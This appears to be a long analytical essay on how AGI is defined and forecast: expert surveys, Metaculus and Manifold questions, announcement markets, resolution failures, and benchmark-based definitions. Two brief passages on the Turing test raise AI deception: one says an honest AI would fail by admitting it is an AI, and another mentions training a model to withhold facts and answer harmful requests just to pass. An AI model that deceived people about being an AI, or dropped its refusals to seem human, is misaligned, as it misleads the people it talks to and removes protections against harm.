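In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions). It rewarded participants for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, collected the results on AI timelines.

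One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests, adapted from criteria on Metaculus. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions from many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This is a declaration definition with Bostrom as the only judge, and because the question ran to 2100, it would probably need a substitute for him.

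Between November 2022 and February 2023, participants received a follow-up survey with definitions based on labour and economic growth. It offered no reward for accuracy.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% by 2050 | 45.5% by 2050 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 74.8% by 2100 | 85% by 2100 |
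| Follow-up: AGI, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| Follow-up: transformative AI, as world GDP more than 15% above its previous annual peak | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |
| Follow-up: the same GDP condition, without the label | 3% by 2100 | 10% by 2100 |

Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AI that could replace human labour by 2070. The groups were not identical, since fewer than 35 superforecasters answered each of the tournament's AGI questions and 78 answered the follow-up. Even so, a reader who saw both forecasts labelled only "AGI" would think the superforecasters had changed their minds.

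The answers to the two GDP questions are stranger. Both groups gave the 2100 deadline a lower probability than the 2070 deadline, even though world GDP that passes the mark by 2070 has also passed it by 2100. Each question had the same number of respondents, 78 superforecasters and 58 experts, so a change of sample probably doesn't explain the result. Some people presumably saw the words "transformative AI" and answered with their own idea of it instead of the definition provided. The same could happen with a contract that gives "AGI" a special meaning, which is a reason to choose a more neutral name for the condition.

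### Named indicators and a vote on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented the first results in November 2025. Most of the panel's questions avoid the word "AGI" and ask about narrower indicators, such as whether AI will solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers hiring and valuations at technology companies. In 2026, its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* added questions about financial losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model.

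An indicator with a named source can resolve quickly. In a survey wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast already looked too low, but there was no dispute about what it meant.

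The same wave also included a question about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Human performance in 2025 is the standard, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

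The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens. After accounting for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by then, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

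The shift from 2047 to 2050 in three years may reflect different definitions and respondents rather than greater caution among experts. The new definition is easier to meet in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. It is harder in others, because the system must be on sale and beat very good professionals. When the panel repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, forecasts rose. The scale puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

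On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 9 or above by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Still, it suggests that some of them expect AI to rival agriculture in importance before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. A government that waited for AI to meet that definition before acting could therefore act too late.

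Recent forecasts have also tended to be too cautious about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The 2022 and 2023 medians are best read as a record of what researchers thought then. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

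The panel itself judges its AGI question, whereas the HLMI question had no judge. Forecasters therefore have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress. An earlier question shows how easily people confuse the two. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The Institute reported the answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected its report, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

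A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23% and sees no chance of it winning a majority. Another panelist might also answer 23% after seeing a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.

The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority. But the Institute's post gives two versions of its AGI definition. A footnote says that AI must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, while the main text requires only the 90th percentile. If AI one day outperforms nine in ten professionals but not the best, panelists could vote differently depending on which version they remember.

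## Forecasting platforms: how AGI questions have been written and resolved

Unlike a survey organizer, a forecasting platform has to determine whether human-level AI has arrived so that it can resolve its questions. The two longest-running questions of this kind are on Metaculus and date from 2020. One concerns the first "weakly general" AI system and the other the first "general" one. In mid-2026 Metaculus listed both as open, with at least 1,800 forecasters each.

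### Weakly general AI

For the easier question, a single unified system has to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could do:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a program and a person and try to tell which is which, of the type that would earn silver in a contest called the Loebner Prize;
- answer Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to;
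- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

By February 2026, AI had arguably met the first three requirements. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Those are three different models, but a single current model could presumably match all of them. The bigger problem is that the Turing test and SAT results don't quite fit the question's wording.

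The Winograd result is the best established. In a typical schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and the program must identify what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. A 2016 contest offered $25,000 to any program that reached 90% accuracy, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reports that the entrants fell some way short. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the best language models as close to the maximum score.

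A resolver can easily check a model's SAT score, but not whether its training data met the question's limit on SAT exams. Past exams are all over the internet, so a leading model has very probably seen more than ten, and developers rarely disclose what they train on. A resolver who applied the limit strictly might never find a model that qualifies, while one who ignored it could have accepted GPT-4.

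The Turing test is the most troublesome criterion because the contest it refers to no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) reconstructs the rules from archived pages. In the 2018 final, each program faced four judges in turn. Each judge spent 25 minutes exchanging instant messages with the program and a person, and a program that fooled half the judges would win silver. That year's best entrant, Mitsuku, fell far short. The organizers held the contest once more, in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it.

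The post also observes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If a program imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, each of them picks it as the human with probability ½. The chance of fooling at least two of the four is then

$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^4 - 4\left(\tfrac12\right)^4 = \tfrac{11}{16} \approx 69\%.$$

A program that imitated humans perfectly would still fail almost one contest in three, so it is unclear what passing "reliably" could mean. To pass nine times in ten, a program would have to seem more human than the human participants, persuading each judge about 68% of the time.

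GPT-4.5 has exceeded that rate in an easier test. When researchers prompted it to act human, participants picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time, as a trader noted on *AGI When?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold. At 73%, it would win silver in 94% of contests. But those conversations lasted only five minutes, and another trader, who had tried the experiment, thought the other participants were poor judges. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) did not limit the length of conversations, and GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, failed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed the Turing test.

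A judge can also identify a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and see whether it refuses. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, pointed out that a bot that can give the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human either. A developer could train a model to withhold facts and answer harmful requests, but would have little reason to do so except to pass the test.

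Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed as ambiguous in March 2025 because the contest had ended. It had opened two years after the final contest and attracted five forecasters. The weakly general question is safer because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver. Metaculus' general policy is to try to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent unless the question rules that out. Someone still has to organize the equivalent, and an administrator has to decide whether it is close enough.

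*Montezuma's Revenge* was the only item that Mollick considered still outstanding. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited it as a reason to bet against. The game is a good example of a trivial pathway, since the date may depend mostly on whether a capable developer tries. Late in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by April 2026, so they do not seem to have thought it especially hard. The wording is also a problem, because a language model has probably read walkthroughs of the game, and a strict resolver could object that it had not learned from the screen alone.

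### General AI

The harder question has a different set of criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy that follows Metaculus's resolution, gives in full. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people;
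- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic fields;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

The exam questions are the easiest of these. By February 2025 GPT-4o had averaged 88.7% on MMLU, according to *Forecasting AGI*, and developers have released much stronger models since. A resolver would still need the score for each subject, because an average doesn't show whether a model reached 75% in all of them.

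The best APPS score that *Forecasting AGI* found was GPT-4's 22%, because few leading models had been tested on it. *Forecasting AGI* guessed from another coding benchmark that OpenAI's o3 would score above 50%. Models have become far better at programming since then, but developers report results on newer tests, so someone would have to run APPS specially. The benchmark could also contain mistakes, and if more than 10% of its problems have faulty checks, even a perfect programmer would miss the 90% mark.

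*Forecasting AGI* considered assembling the model car the most likely cause of delay, because robotics was behind coding. The furniture-assembly tests used in research don't settle the matter, since *Agentic Cognitive Depth* describes them as narrow and simulated. Many readers would also consider this criterion irrelevant. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't handle small plastic parts would transform the economy without resolving the question.

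It is also unclear what counts as a single system. The criteria exclude a set of specialized subsystems "cobbled together", and require enough integration that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or identify parts while building the car. A language model that directs a separate robot controller could do both, but a strict judge could still count them as two systems.

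The question can resolve in three ways, whichever happens first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four criteria. The developers of an existing system can make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. Or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. In each case the question resolves to the date on which the system and its capabilities first became public, which may be well before anyone rules on it.

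The developers' statement makes this partly a definition by declaration, but a fairly strict one, because a company must vouch for four specific abilities. A company without a robotics programme could not honestly do so. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but this did not resolve the question. The committee is useful if nobody runs the tests, but it gives the question's author a say in the result. Metaculus now tells question authors to leave all such decisions to its administrators.

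### How the forecasts have moved

The early figures for weakly general AI come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The latest figure for general AI comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which was still open in November 2026.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
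|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | mid-2030 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | | April 2030 |

Between 2020 and 2023, forecasters moved their date for weakly general AI about 25 years earlier. It then moved 20 months later, although AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. The most likely explanation is that, as AI gets better at everything else, the date depends more on whether somebody will organize an expert Turing test and teach a model to play an Atari game, and better models do little to make either happen. The date for general AI has moved by less than a year since early 2025, perhaps for similar reasons.

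Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. In mid-2026, the median forecast was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken together, the forecasts suggest that superintelligence might arrive before an AI that meets the general AI question's criteria, which include building a model Ferrari. However, medians don't strictly add up in this way, and different people answered each question.

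Few people who quote these dates mention the criteria. A headline that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in 2023 described the weakly general question as a prediction of "human-like AI". Metaculus also has questions that depend on the date of AGI, such as what the US employment rate and world GDP growth will be five years after AGI, and whether humans will be extinct by then. If the AGI question resolves on a technicality, all of those forecasts start from the wrong year.

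In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's author will feel comfortable using the term "AGI" for the system that resolves the Metaculus question. They gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but only seven people had traded.

### Manifold's markets

On Manifold, the person who writes a market usually settles it too. The site's staff have defended this, arguing that it lets people ask about anything with little effort. The market *AGI When?*, whose forecast appears on the site's page about AI, resolves to the year when a system exists that could pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Manifold describes the criteria as a draft that may change to match the spirit of the question. It refers traders to a Metaculus question and a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for details.

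Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires judges with doctoral-level expertise in AI, human participants with doctoral-level expertise in a science, and interviews of at least two hours. In late 2025, its median forecast was May 2029. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is about the Kurzweil bet, and at about the same time the forecast was 85%.

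When a trader asked who was planning to hold such a test, another said they knew of nobody. A third thought that the organizers of the Kurzweil bet had committed to holding one in 2029. One trader suggested that the most likely way for any of these markets to resolve was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede their bet without a test, so anyone trading on *AGI When?* is betting partly on the opinions of those two people.

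Even the last year on the list, 2049, caused confusion. A trader who had bet heavily on "after 2025" worried that they might lose everything if AGI came in 2051. Others explained in the comments that the 2049 option also covers all later years.

Manifold's dates are hard to compare with those on Metaculus because Metaculus displays a median, while Manifold displays a probability-weighted average of the years, which a small chance of a very late date can pull upwards. At one point *AGI When?* showed 2031 as the expected year, but a trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 at the latest.

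Another Manifold market relies on its author's judgment to avoid resolving on a technicality. The standard is a "drop-in remote worker", meaning AI that employers would commonly have good reason to use instead of hiring a person. The author keeps adding to a list of answers to traders' questions and told people not to trade until they were satisfied with it. The author will be sceptical of companies' claims to have AGI. The author also trades in the market, but promises to explain the decision, listen to objections and hand the decision to someone else if necessary.

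One of the requirements was that the AI pass a long Turing test. A trader objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI, which would make the question about when AI becomes both intelligent and deceptive. The author suggested having the human participants pretend to be AI versions of themselves, so that judges could not learn anything by asking participants whether they were AIs. The trader doubted that anyone would ever run such a test and recommended dropping the requirement.

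Relying on an author is also risky because authors can leave. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several similar markets deleted their account. Someone then proposed resolving these markets the same way as *AGI When?*, which would replace the creator's definition with a Turing test after people had already traded. Similarly, if a contract lost its only arbiter, the parties would have to renegotiate the definition when each side already knew which version it preferred.

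### Markets on announcements

A declaration is much easier to check. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) opened in December 2025 with a deadline of 31 July 2026. It required an official speaking for a national government to use the term "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" and claim that the government, or an organization in its country, had achieved it. A French minister's statement that the United States had AGI would not count, nor would a casual remark or an announcement of "superintelligence" or "transformative AI".

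The criteria are carefully drafted, and almost any newspaper reader could apply them. The drawback, acknowledged in the question's notes, is that experts' opinions would not affect the result, so forecasters should consider governments' political incentives as well as technical progress. A government could satisfy the criteria with a false boast, or fail to satisfy them by keeping a real system secret or calling it something else.

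The main real-money markets work in the same way. Kalshi, an exchange, has a market on whether any company will announce AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reported that the price implied a 64% chance before 2029 and 71% before 2030, as of about June 2026. For a separate market on OpenAI alone, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gave 15% before 2027 and 44% before 2030, as of about April 2026. *Forecasting AGI* recorded that in February 2025, traders gave OpenAI a 24% chance on Kalshi and a 27% chance on Polymarket of announcing AGI that year. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025.

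A company has to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not qualify. These exclusions rule out most marketing language, but a sentence can imply an achievement without claiming it. Greg Brockman, for example, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" without saying that OpenAI had achieved AGI, so traders could have argued for either resolution. A rule that covers any company, public or private, also needs terms to stop someone from founding a company and announcing AGI to make money.

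Traders can correctly predict an announcement of AGI while learning very little about AI. *Forecasting AGI* makes this point about the OpenAI market, whose price probably overstated the chance of AGI because the company could announce it for publicity. Metaculus had a narrower question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved "no" without difficulty, but that result is better evidence of how OpenAI marketed GPT-5 than of what the model could do.

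### Why questions go unresolved

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The researchers, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, used AI agents to write 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, on subjects such as court cases, elections and hurricanes. Other agents then rejected any that seemed ambiguous, uninteresting or hard to resolve, and 1,499 were left after duplicates were removed.

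An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of these by hand and found that three needed to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues started from the assumption that every annulment rate was equally likely, which gives an estimate of

$$\frac{3+1}{100+2} \approx 3.9\%,$$

with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The interval just includes Metaculus's 8%, and the comparison isn't quite fair anyway. All of FutureSearch's questions resolved within about three months, whereas many on Metaculus stay open for years, during which a source can vanish or an assumption fail. Other forecasters who only read the questions were less impressed, and judged 12 of 149, also about 8%, to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

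All three failures involved missing data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. In the other two, the sources named in the questions did not publish the figures needed to resolve them. A question about AGI could fail in the same way if it relies on a developer's disclosure or a benchmark that nobody maintains.

Metaculus also lists overlooked outcomes and failed assumptions as reasons for annulling questions. For example, it once asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026, but the feature already existed. Administrators annul questions that have no realistic way to resolve "no" as well, because forecasters would do best by saying "yes" whatever they believed. Forecasts of human extinction have the reverse problem, since forecasters do best by saying "no". Open-ended questions about AGI avoid rewarding "yes" in this way only if they have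 a final date and a default answer.

### Remedies

The oldest way to make a question easier to resolve is to add detail. Metaculus advises question writers to put lengthy details in fine print, and its administrators can clarify a question after it opens. They do so most readily while the question is new, because a later change could harm people who forecast under the old reading. However, fine print can make a question differ from what people think they are predicting.

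Kalshi ran a market on whether student debt would be forgiven. Its rules were clear about what counted as broad relief, and they required the relief to come through a law or an executive order. The government then announced broad relief by another route, so the market resolved "no" and people who had correctly predicted the policy lost money. Kalshi later changed the page to draw attention to the condition. More detail in the rules would not have helped these traders, because a detail already in the rules caused their loss.

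For roughly the top 1% of its questions by potential impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria with authority to choose the answer that fits the question best. If a member becomes unavailable, Metaculus can find a replacement, which removes the problem of the deleted account. Councils should reduce the number of ambiguous results because they can nearly always choose an answer, so a low rate of ambiguity is poor evidence that they choose correctly. Forecasters also have to predict the council's opinion, as they do with the Forecasting Research Institute's vote on AGI.

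AI resolvers can check large numbers of questions with less expert time. FutureSearch had three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro look up each answer, and used a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, when they disagreed, which happened on 131 of the 1,499 questions. Measured against the human expert's results on the sample of 100, the system made four mistakes, giving an estimated error rate of 4.9%. The expert, with help from AI, took an average of 13 minutes per question.

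Two of the four mistakes were wrong answers, and in the other two the system answered a question it should have annulled. It recognized only one of the three broken questions. Over the whole set it annulled five, all of them through Opus, while the expert's rate would imply about 45. The Gemini agents tended to rely on search results without checking whether the question allowed that source, and they had trouble establishing that an obscure event had not happened. These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But the system was weakest at recognizing when a question's wording no longer applies, and a resolver for AGI questions needs to do that.

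AI may also reduce the need for public questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, so someone with an unusual question no longer has to find a market whose criteria fit. Alexander complains that existing platforms are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". However, an AI's accuracy on questions that resolve is weak evidence of its accuracy on a question too vague to resolve.

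An index combines forecasts on many small questions into one number, so that nobody has to define the large concept precisely. Metaculus introduced indexes on a scale from −100 to 100. An author chooses the questions, gives each a weight and decides whether a "yes" should raise or lower the total. For the AGI Readiness Index, workshop participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and proposed things they would want to know about the world just before it did. Each participant then had ten points to distribute among the proposals. Two of the eight top-scoring questions tied for first place, one about laws requiring audits, transparency and compliance with companies' own safety policies, and the other about a public list of AI incidents.

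Suppose each question counts as 100 if it resolves favourably and −100 if it doesn't. An index has two questions, one with three times the weight of the other. If forecasters give the heavier one a 60% chance of a favourable result and the lighter one 20%, the index is

$$\frac{3 \times 20 + 1 \times (-60)}{4} = 0.$$

Annulling one of the eight questions does limited damage to the index, which is an advantage over a definition that requires every condition to hold. But the same index value of zero could also come from two questions at 50% each, and Metaculus accepts that an author may choose the weights by intuition. A trigger based on an index would need an agreed threshold as well as agreed weights. Someone who wanted to delay the trigger could focus on whichever heavily weighted item was easiest to influence.

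## Benchmarks: definitions by test score

Each of the two main AGI questions on Metaculus depends on four tests that the question's author picked. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose the tests in *A Definition of AGI* more systematically, using research on human intelligence. They define AGI as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score each system from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known critics.

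### Ten abilities, ten points each

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have used these correlations to sort mental abilities into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow one version of this hierarchy, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from it, made each worth ten points, and left out physical abilities such as touch and movement.

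| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a long manual, writing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to multivariable calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, pattern puzzles, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
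| Working memory | Keeping track of lists, sounds, pictures or a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling names and instructions days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech and rhythm, talking naturally | 0 | 6 |
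| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system earns points by passing smaller tests. For the two points in common sense, it must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and above 80% on a set about everyday morality. It gets full marks in science if it earns the top grade on Advanced Placement exams in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology. American high school students take these exams for college credit.

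In one test of long-term memory, a tester introduces the AI to several fictional people, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks in a new session what one of those people does for a living. The AI can't use search or other outside tools. In another test, a user asks the AI always to use the Oxford comma, and the tester checks after a week's worth of experience whether it still does so without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory because they stop learning once their training ends.

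### Whether the score can settle a question

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is a list of tasks that anyone can try on a system, with example questions and, for some tasks, named benchmarks. They describe it as "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset" and accept that different graders will reach different totals. Graders can replace outdated tests with better ones, which should help the definition last, but a forecasting question that used the score would have to name the grader.

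The grader would also have to fill some gaps. For some tasks, reaching the pass mark is enough if checks show that the system has not memorized the answers. For others, such as planning, the system must reach the pass mark, but the paper does not specify what would be enough. The tasks on remembering voices and sounds have examples but no pass mark. Four more points depend on the paper's private pattern puzzles, so outside graders would need to find substitutes.

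The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. The top Advanced Placement grade often puts a pupil in about the top fifth of exam takers, and full marks on the pattern puzzles require scoring in the top tenth of people. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone with a college degree. They don't report total scores for a sample of people, so it is unclear how far short of "AGI" a typical graduate would fall.

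There is also no regular source of new scores. On their project page, Hendrycks and colleagues list results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) came out in November and still relied on their original table, although developers had released much stronger models by then.

One co-author, Adam Khoja, has nonetheless used the score in a forecast. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a repost of the essay, he said that newer models had made him more confident, but he wrote the threshold as "AGI Score >= 95". The published totals are whole numbers, so a model could score exactly 95 and meet only the second threshold.

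### What an average hides

A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth scores

$$9 \times 10\% + 0\% = 90\%.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system scoring 90% with no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. But a contract has to resolve to yes or no, so it also needs a rule for combining the ten results.

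Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes one that penalizes unevenness. If $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ are the scores on the ten abilities, their generalized mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the weakest abilities count for more, and when $p$ is very negative only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above the current published total) to 24%. The score of the system with nine perfect scores and one zero also drops, from 90% to about 38%.

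A single zero score would make $M_p$ zero whenever $p$ is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The choice of number strongly affects the result. At $p = 0$, GPT-5 scores 16% if the replacement is a millionth of full marks, but would score about 39% if it were a hundredth. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason the share of puzzles a model solves should equal its share of human ability.

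A minimum score for each ability would be simpler. Khoja's threshold has a similar effect, because a system that loses no more than five points in total must get at least half marks in every ability.

The right strictness for the rule depends on its use. An ordinary average is too generous for a claim that a system matches people in every area, but a strict rule could delay a trigger meant for one dangerous ability. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A law aimed at those dangers should rely on direct tests for them.

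The equal weights are also a judgment. Abstract reasoning predicts how well people do on other mental tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not want to assume the same of AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined whether AI models' scores on different benchmarks still rise and fall together. A single factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so the decline may not be real. If it is real, two systems with the same average are becoming less likely to have the same abilities.

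A more basic objection is that human abilities may be the wrong standard. *A bad definition of AGI*, a forum post, describes fictional wolf-like creatures that think together in packs by exchanging high-pitched sounds. A pack can hold a conversation, though each member is only as intelligent as a wolf. An AI could likewise reach human-level results by such different means that tests of human memory or attention would be a poor measure of its abilities.

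### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other compares performance with people's, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". A chess program can be narrow and superhuman, while a chatbot can be general and only emerging. The grid is useful for discussion because it shows whether people disagree about generality or performance.

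The grid does not supply a test that could settle a question. A general system must handle "a wide range" of tasks, a phrase that Todd considers vague in *Do we already have AGI?*. Researchers even disagree about where the grid originally placed language models. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that it placed them at "Emerging AGI", while Krakauer writes that it placed them at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI. Forecasters would probably find it even harder to agree on where a new system belongs.

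Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a test. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the eight. Evaluators would give AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions. The human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, and a system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of that sample it outperformed.

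Burnell and colleagues describe one system that beats the human median on all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile on all ten, but they do not name either as the threshold for AGI, so a question writer would have to choose. Well below half of people would beat the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would, but the real share is higher because human abilities are correlated.

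Measurement error would also delay a positive result. Suppose a system is above the median on all ten faculties, and the test for each faculty has an independent 90% chance of detecting this. The chance that all ten tests do is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

The larger obstacle is that many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues judge existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When the framework was published in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly announced a public competition to build the missing tests (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026). The framework is a good design for a resolvable definition, but it won't be usable until suitable tests are available.

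### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

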